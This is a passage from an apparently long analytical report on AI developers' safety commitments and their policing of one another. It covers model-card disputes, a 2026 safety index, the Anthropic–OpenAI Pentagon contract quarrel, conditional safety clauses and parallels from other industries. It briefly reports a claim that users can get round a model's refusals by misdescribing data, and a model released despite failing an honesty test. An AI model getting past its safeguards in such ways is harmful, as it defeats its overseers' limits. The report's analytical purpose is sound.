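Competitors' staff led the public accusation in only one of the eight cases, and an outsider had spoken up three days before them. Fear of retaliation would explain this fairly well. An OpenAI researcher who criticised Google's three-week delay in April 2025 would quickly have faced criticism over Deep Research, and Meta was open to the same charge if it complained about thin cards. xAI had never published a card for any model, so competitors could criticise it for that without inviting an equally damaging reply. But if fear of retaliation were the explanation, Anthropic, whose record was cleaner than most,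 should have spoken up about Google. Marks did mention Google's release practices, but only in July, as a concession while criticising xAI.

Eight cases are too few to establish how often competitors monitor each other, and the sample is biased because it includes only cases that became public. If a researcher at one company tells a friend at another that a card is overdue, and the card goes up the next morning, outsiders never learn about the complaint. Competitors' employees may also have prompted some of the journalists who asked the questions. The table can't count either kind of monitoring, or any breach that nobody noticed.

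News coverage, by contrast, favours accusations by competitors, because a dispute between famous companies makes a better story than criticism from a think tank. Beatrice Nolan of Fortune wrote or co-wrote reports that mention seven of the eight cases, so the sample depends heavily on one reporter's judgement of what was worth covering. If other journalists share the usual preference for stories about conflict, they would have reported more attacks by competitors had there been more. Competitors therefore probably seldom accuse each other publicly over missing safety reports, but how often they complain in private is unknown.

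### The index of July 2026

Watchdogs have also tried to grade every large developer by the same standard, which avoids the bias towards newsworthy cases. The best-known attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The overall score is the average across the six areas, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December.

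| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
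| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | |

xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. Its fourth place had meant little, since in December only 0.19 points separated the companies from fourth to eighth, less than the step from a D to a D+. The fall in its score is more telling, because it lost almost half its points. Its grade for information sharing went from C to D and its grade for governance from D to F. For the first time it didn't return the questionnaire. In December the institute had credited xAI with publishing a safety framework. In July it listed no progress at all, and it complained that nothing in xAI's procedures connected a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI released despite a failing score on its own honesty test, had shown the same weakness a year earlier.

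Small changes in these scores mean very little. OpenAI dropped a grade when its score fell by 0.03 points. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on military work and major safety incidents, two experts left the panel, and one joined. Meta's rise and the falls of xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to suggest real changes, though the change in panel could account for part of the movement.

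Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts are prominent advocates who worry a great deal about advanced AI, which also matters when weighing the index. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safeguards they need. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but not why the company, an original signatory of the Seoul commitments, still had to be told in July 2026 to publish a full safety framework.

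The institute's most worrying finding was that the top companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". None had to break a promise to do it, since each can rewrite its own framework. Critics who look only for broken promises will miss this kind of retreat and may even encourage it, because a developer that expects trouble whenever it misses a commitment can protect itself by committing to less.

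### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked companies only against the eight White House commitments of 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and answered them for all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

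The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. xAI had not signed, so it had no score.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped them sell. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capability reports also advertise the models. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it describes. Some companies may protect their weights well and have good reasons to keep the details secret. They had promised the White House that they would secure the weights, but had not promised to publish how.

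The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other signatories. There are simpler explanations for this gap than competitive monitoring among members. The members are among the richest developers and attract the most attention, and several of the other signatories, such as Salesforce and Adobe, mainly build products rather than frontier models. Companies that signed in the first round also scored higher, averaging 69% against 45% for those in the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the promises better.

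### Whether public criticism moves the scores

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure". Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half of them now answer the questionnaire, when almost none were interested at first. But the number of companies answering was five in both December 2025 and July 2026, when the institute graded one more company. Meta had started answering and xAI had stopped. Answering the questionnaire shows that a company cares about its grade, but not necessarily that it cares about safety.

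The grades follow no clear pattern. xAI received the harshest public criticism of 2025 and then lost almost half its score. Google's score hardly changed, although 60 legislators criticized the company in August. Meta improved most, and the reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework. But the institute also observed that five companies, including Meta, had published or expanded their frameworks as deadlines approached under American and European law. Nobody can tell from the scores how much the criticism contributed, because there are so few companies and critics and lawmakers were pressing all of them at once. The White House study helps even less, because it measured each company only once, before any of the cases in the table.

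The cases with known dates are better evidence that criticism works, at least for getting documents published. Google published more each time critics found something missing, and xAI released its first model card after a summer of complaints. Both companies were asked for a particular document, which they could supply without changing a product or delaying a model. OpenAI released nothing when critics said it had broken the law, perhaps because publishing the missing risk tiers would have looked like an admission.

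Indexes may also work more slowly, by helping campaigners put pressure on companies. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kogen (2024) on an older ranking, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on how they respect their users' rights. Kogen read the ranking organisation's internal papers and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 campaign groups. The ranking helped by giving campaigners clear, newsworthy facts to use against the companies. If AI indexes work the same way, competitors can use them too. A developer that ranks first can cite the institute's table instead of making its own comparison, and so avoid the suspicion that Barak met when he made one himself.

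## Counter-accusations and promises that depend on rivals

Google and xAI eventually answered their critics by publishing the missing model cards. An accused developer can also attack its accuser, or cite its competitors' conduct as a reason to promise less. In the last week of February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic quarreled over contracts with the American military, and Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, arguing that it made little sense for one company to bind itself alone.

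### The dispute over military contracts

By early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks and wanted the company to accept "any lawful use" of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He thought mass surveillance could be lawful, because the government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them.

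The next day, President Trump announced that federal agencies would drop Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously applied only to foreign firms. That same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) followed on Saturday. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against automated high-stakes decisions, but it had accepted "all lawful purposes". To protect its red lines, it relied on running the models only in the cloud behind its own filters, keeping security-cleared staff involved, and tying the limits to existing law in the contract. It claimed, without giving evidence, that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, "including Anthropic's", and that other laboratories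 had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work. Yet OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic, and asked the government to offer every developer the same terms.

Amodei had written to his staff of more than 2,000 within hours of Friday's announcements. The Information, a technology news site, published the memo on 4 March, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes much of it. Amodei estimated that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model lacks information about whether a human will approve a strike or whether the data it is analysing came from Americans, and that a user can often get round its refusals by misdescribing the data. He also called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch" and accused its chief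 executive, Sam Altman, of undercutting public support for Anthropic so that the government could punish it more easily.

Altman answered on 5 March that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, but he did not address the safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, read this as a veiled reply to a line in the memo accusing Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump".

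### What changed before and after the leak

OpenAI made its main change to the contract on 2 March, two days before the memo leaked. The original wording ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The new wording ruled out deliberate tracking or surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services under the agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it.

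Several groups had pressed for the change. OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and some users cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and moved to Claude, The Decoder reported. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar. Altman told staff that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Anthropic may still have contributed to the new wording. Amodei's public statement of 26 February had described the gap it addressed, the legal purchase of personal data. Many others pointed out the same gap once OpenAI published its terms, so nobody can say how much his statement mattered. But if Anthropic influenced the contract, it was more likely through that specific public argument than through the memo.

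The clearest result of the leak was an apology from Amodei. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote on 5 March that he was sorry for the memo's tone, that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that it was six days old and out of date. He did not withdraw any specific criticism of the contract. Nolan reports that the memo annoyed people who had been broadly sympathetic to Anthropic, because many of the OpenAI employees Amodei mocked had signed letters supporting Anthropic.

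Some of the memo's criticism still applied after the amendment. Lawyers and employees worried that words such as "deliberate" and "intentionally" still allowed the government to watch Americans incidentally. The new language did not address weapons. Amodei had warned that the Pentagon's policy on human control of weapons was no real constraint, because Hegseth could change it alone. OpenAI maintained that its contract fixed the laws and policies in force at signing. In the passage it published, however, the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and only the testing requirement cites a dated directive. An OpenAI official said on the day of the leak that the two sides were still negotiating the safeguards, so the published wording may not have been final.

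### Staff who took a competitor's side

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had meanwhile publicly supported Anthropic in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and the total had reached nearly 900 by 10 March. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories argued that the government could divide the companies only if they did not know each other's positions. More than 100 Google AI employees separately wrote to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same red lines, according to The Decoder.

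Dean and roughly 30 or more other employees of the two companies then signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the designation. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that blacklisting a leading company would damage the whole American industry. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, also reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal.

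These employees had less to gain than Amodei or Altman, because they were asking their own employers to turn down government work and helping a competitor that might take those employers' customers. That makes them more believable, but it gave them no power over the decision. OpenAI did tighten its contract after its staff objected. Google had made its own deal with the Pentagon by early May, and Fortune (2026) reported that organised protest inside the company consisted mainly of another letter, with about a thousand signatures. Staff had more influence in 2018, when their objections helped persuade Google not to renew its work on drone surveillance images for the Pentagon's Project Maven, which Amazon and Microsoft then took over.

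### How to judge a competitor's accusation

Both companies had money at stake in the dispute. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps, while the State Department and other agencies began moving from Anthropic to OpenAI. If a commercial interest were enough to discredit a claim, listeners would have to ignore nearly everything one developer says about another. They can better judge a claim by asking whether outsiders can check it, whether it is based on a norm stated in advance, and whether the accuser meets that norm.

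| Accusation | Can outsiders check it? | Is there a stated norm? | Does the accuser meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and Marks: xAI released Grok 4 without a model card | Yes | Yes, in the practices xAI affirmed at Seoul | Their employers usually did, though OpenAI had published late and had skipped GPT-4.1 |
| Amodei: OpenAI's contract does not protect its own red lines | Partly, from the published wording | Yes, OpenAI announced the red lines | Anthropic lost its contracts rather than accept such terms |
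| Amodei: the safeguards are 80% theatre | No | No | Unclear |
| OpenAI: other laboratories cut guardrails for national security work | No, without their contracts and models | Only OpenAI's own standard | By its own account |

The memo contained one fairly strong accusation and several weak ones. In the strong one, Amodei judged OpenAI by limits it had set for itself, and Anthropic had suffered heavily for insisting on the same limits. Most readers probably remembered the insults, but Amodei wrote the memo for his own staff and would presumably have left them out if he had wanted to persuade outsiders.

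A claim that fails these tests may still be true, and other developers may well have removed safeguards for military customers, as OpenAI said. But readers who cannot check the claim must rely on the word of a company that had just won business from a competitor. OpenAI could have made the comparison far more convincing by publishing its own full contract and challenging Anthropic to do the same.

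An accusation can also pass all three tests and still be selective, because the tests help a listener decide whether to believe it but don't show which breaches the accuser chose to overlook. Marks and Barak were right about the missing card, yet competitors' staff had said little publicly about Google's late card.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

A developer can also respond to competitors' failings through a conditional clause, a passage in its safety framework that lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor acts without comparable ones.

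In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision about rivals to its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so: it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

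The clause has a plausible rationale. If criminals can already get help with a biological weapon from an unprotected model, OpenAI prevents less harm by blocking the same help in its own. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. A competitor's uncontrollable model does not make OpenAI's safer, and a second such model would add to the danger.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Without a required level of confidence, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards without invoking the clause, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it had.

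OpenAI was still applying this framework on 1 September 2026, when it rated its model Astra "critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of September, it was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards, as *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explains. No replacement for the April 2025 version seems to have appeared since.

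Google DeepMind made a similar reservation two months before OpenAI did. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. Google has since strengthened the framework, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026).

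Anthropic went further and dropped a safety commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 removed the commitment on 24 February 2026, two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

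The latest version appears to be 3.4, in force since 8 July. In it, Anthropic (2026) separates what it will do regardless of competitors, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from more ambitious recommendations for the industry. The company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when competitors' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more. Most of the appendix concerns "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

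| What Anthropic would need to know | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
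| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore treat missing evidence in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its stronger safeguards until it can confirm that a competitor lacks them. Anthropic takes on its extra obligations only once it has good evidence about its competitors, and it admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information". It can still pause at any time and says it would strongly consider doing so, but the appendix does not require it to without such evidence.

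The requirement to know about every competitor is especially hard to meet. If there are five competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence that each is safe, it has only a 33% chance of getting such evidence about all five. A single secretive competitor could release Anthropic from the obligation.

### A two-firm example

A conditional promise can make a competitor more careful. Suppose two developers release one model after another and earn these invented amounts from each release:

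| | Competitor is careful | Competitor cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A careful developer earns | 6 | 1 |
| A developer that cuts corners earns | 8 | 3 |

If developer A promises to be careful whatever happens, developer B can earn 8 from each release by cutting corners, compared with 6 by being careful. If A instead promises to be careful only as long as B is, B still gains 2 on the first release where it cuts corners, but A lowers its safeguards from the next release on, and B then earns 3 per release instead of 6. B therefore does better to stay careful if it expects the race to continue.

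The threat works because B benefits from A's restraint. A careful competitor is slower and less likely to cause a disaster that would damage the whole industry. If B earned 8 by cutting corners regardless of what A did, A's clause would not deter it, and both developers would be careless. The clause would also fail to deter B if B expected its next model to win the race outright, since it would then have no later releases at stake.

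A developer with a conditional clause may lower its safeguards because it has misjudged its competitor. Suppose two careful developers both have such clauses, and after each release each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the other has cut corners. The mistaken developer lowers its safeguards. The other sees a real reduction and does the same, and neither goes back. Five releases involve ten of these judgments, so the chance that both developers are still careful afterward is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%. In the other 65% of cases, both have lowered their safeguards although both preferred to be careful, and each thinks the other started it. Cutting the chance of a mistake to 1% raises the chance that both are still careful to 90%.

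Real mistakes are unlikely to be random. The developer that lowers its safeguards first gains an extra 2 immediately, so a company under commercial pressure may be too easily convinced that its competitor is reckless. Real breaches can also go unnoticed, especially in security and in the internal use of unreleased models, and a conditional clause will do little to deter those.

OpenAI's conditions would reduce the damage. Rigorous confirmation should make mistakes rarer, and a public announcement would give the accused developer a chance to correct a mistake before anyone copied it. Having to stay more protective than its competitor would limit how far OpenAI's own standards could fall, if it judged the competitor's standards correctly.

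Conditional clauses therefore make inaccurate monitoring more harmful. Ordinarily, a false accusation mainly hurts the accused developer. Where competitors have conditional clauses, it can also give each of them a reason to weaken its safeguards. The accuser may benefit from this, and it would be judging its own evidence. Outside evaluators such as METR could supply better evidence, but a developer may still hide much from its competitors, as the redactions in METR's October assessment of Anthropic show.

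### The companies' defence and the critics' reply

Anthropic defends its change as the answer to a collective problem. It argues in its current policy that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, accepts part of the defence, preferring honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company would not keep.

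GovAI also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. People who had relied on those promises, perhaps when deciding where to work, have reason to discount the new ones. Anthropic gave up the promise because it feared that reckless developers would race past a careful one that paused, a situation it concedes "has not yet arisen".

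Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, suggests why a conditional promise is particularly fragile between these two companies. Their leaders distrust each other, yet each would have to rely on some judgement of the other's safety work. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that all four leading companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause alone.

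Both sides can cite events from 2026. After Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI supplied the Pentagon with a capable model within a day, which supports Kaplan's argument. But the refusal probably helped make surveillance a public issue, and OpenAI then strengthened its contract. Unilateral restraint also proved manageable for short periods. OpenAI said in August, according to Axios, that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on hold. It released GPT-6 Astra the following month. A year-long pause would be a much harder test, because it might let a competitor take the lead for good.

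In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing development across the whole frontier. On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

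A shared slowdown would depend even more on good information, because each laboratory would need to know whether the others had slowed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the laboratories and for governments to help with monitoring and coordination. Altman later went through three proposals that the industry had discussed with OpenAI's employees, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one of them.

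## Competitors as enforcers in chemicals, nuclear power and car making

Long before AI developers did, companies in other hazardous industries needed to know whether their competitors were being careful. The American chemical companies that adopted a shared code of conduct after the Bhopal disaster cut their pollution no faster than those that didn't. American nuclear utilities inspected each other's plants after the accident at Three Mile Island, and in one case helped force out a company's managers. German carmakers had an agreement not to outdo each other in cleaning diesel exhaust, until one of them reported it to the European Commission.

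### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's own polls showed that people did not distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation.

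Canadian chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in 1985. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created its own version in October 1989 and required all of its members, about 180 companies, to adopt it. The six American codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it decided by how much, and could meet the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Every year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association did not require an outside check of the report. It could expel persistent offenders but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors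 can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the code worked without penalties. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

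King and Lenox added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Emissions depend on a plant's size and what it makes, so they estimated what a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry. A plant's score was the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions. They then combined the scores of each company's plants and measured how much the company improved from year to year.

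Members improved more slowly than non-members, after accounting for differences in size, initial pollution, how well known the companies were and how much they specialised in chemicals. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that compared each company or plant only with itself over time. But that analysis relied only on the small number of companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not made its members improve faster.

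The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began improving faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to the companies that had not joined. If so, it put more pressure on those companies than on its members.

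### Why the code suited poor performers

Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members in 1990. King and Lenox argue that these companies had more to gain from membership. A code that every member appears to follow makes members look alike, which benefits a dirty company more than a clean one. After an accident, a member can also argue that it followed commonly accepted practice and was not negligent. A company that has not yet made the easy improvements has more to learn from other members. Once membership has eased outside pressure, such a company may also make less effort than before.

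The membership figures fit this account but don't prove it. The association had existed since 1872, so many of the dirty companies probably joined before there was a code to hide behind. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join after 1990 or that clean ones were leaving. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look worse.

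Executives of leading companies urged laggards at industry meetings to follow the codes. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked at self-policing in several industries after the 2010 spill, cited an analysis that attributed the programme's success more to this pressure than to the threat of expulsion. But the emissions data show little evidence of success, at least on pollution up to 1996.

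King and Lenox concluded that a code like this may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and don't stand to gain commercially from the judgment. When The Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, reported on the research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005 every member had to obtain third-party certification.

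Two later studies looked for an improvement after that change, and neither found one on average, though some plants may still have benefited. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants owned by members and non-members from 1996 to 2010, correcting for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They found that certification had no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied the frequency and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years, and the average effect was again statistically insignificant.

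These results are hard to reconcile with King's later view, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that the research with Lenox had directly helped the programme to "achieve its promise". The association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports that third parties audit nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) also credits members with a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for similar companies outside the programme, nobody can tell how much of that cut the programme caused.

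Certification may have achieved so little because an auditor can only hold a company to what the code requires, and the original codes required little. The auditors that AI developers hire under the White House accord could face the same problem. An auditor might truthfully report that a company's controls are "operating as intended" even if the company designed them to do little.

### Nuclear power: inspection by other utilities

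In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set and police their own safety standards. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of what followed, Rees judged self-regulation a surprising success. Officials recalled that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the industry's leaders came to see themselves as hostages of each other, because another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

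The National Commission described INPO's methods in 2011 because it wanted to know whether oil companies could copy them. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing the report. They watched the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at matters such as training and maintenance. INPO discouraged inspectors from working through a checklist, because it did not want plants to settle for ticking boxes.

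After the inspection INPO graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or a 4. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

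A bad grade also cost money. The utilities jointly owned a company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, that insured their plants against accidental damage and interruptions. Its staff could read the grades in INPO's office but could not take copies, and it charged plants with better grades lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight. None ever tried, and if one had, the insurer's board would quickly have discussed cancelling its cover.

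INPO had no legal power to close a plant, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. INPO met the regulator four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. INPO established its authority through the case of Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly critical letters, and its concerns prompted the regulator to order a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the plan as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

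Other utilities would have gained almost nothing commercially from Philadelphia Electric's troubles. Most American utilities at the time were local monopolies with regulated prices, so a chief executive who heard that another company's plant had earned a 4 couldn't use the news to win that company's customers. But the other utilities had good reason to fear an accident there, and they sometimes lent staff to struggling plants. King and Lenox compare INPO with Responsible Care and, drawing on Rees, identify three advantages the utilities had: there were fewer of them, regulation limited competition between them, and the government's regulator was a "gorilla in the closet".

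According to the National Commission, the industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns by 2011 and had cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of the 1980s level. It is uncertain how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because the regulator was inspecting the same plants throughout. Researchers also cannot repeat King and Lenox's comparison of members with non-members, because every company licensed to run an American nuclear plant has always belonged to INPO.

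In NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), INPO reported that it had 22 members and that the typical plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output. But emergency shutdowns had risen in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years at record lows, and INPO was finding it hard to meet its goal of halving the number of significant equipment and operating failures. INPO also argued that its inspections depend on secrecy, because staff speak frankly only if they trust it to use their comments privately. The drawback is that people who live near a plant can't find out its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

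### Car making: an agreement not to compete

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Carmakers can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, but the car then needs an AdBlue tank, which empties faster the more thoroughly the system cleans. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter about its decision of 8 July that year, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated the size of these tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also told each other how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use. The agreement lasted from June 2009 to October 2014.

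All the companies could clean exhaust better than the law required, but they avoided competing to do so by agreeing on tanks. *Cartel scandals reveal auto industry its own worst enemy*, by the clean transport campaign group Transport & Environment, repeated an allegation in *Der Spiegel* that the companies had settled on tanks of only eight litres and wanted to avoid "an arms race of tank sizes". The Commission treated the agreement separately from Volkswagen's use of illegal software to cheat in emissions tests. Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) reports that the Commission had no indication that the companies had coordinated the cheating.

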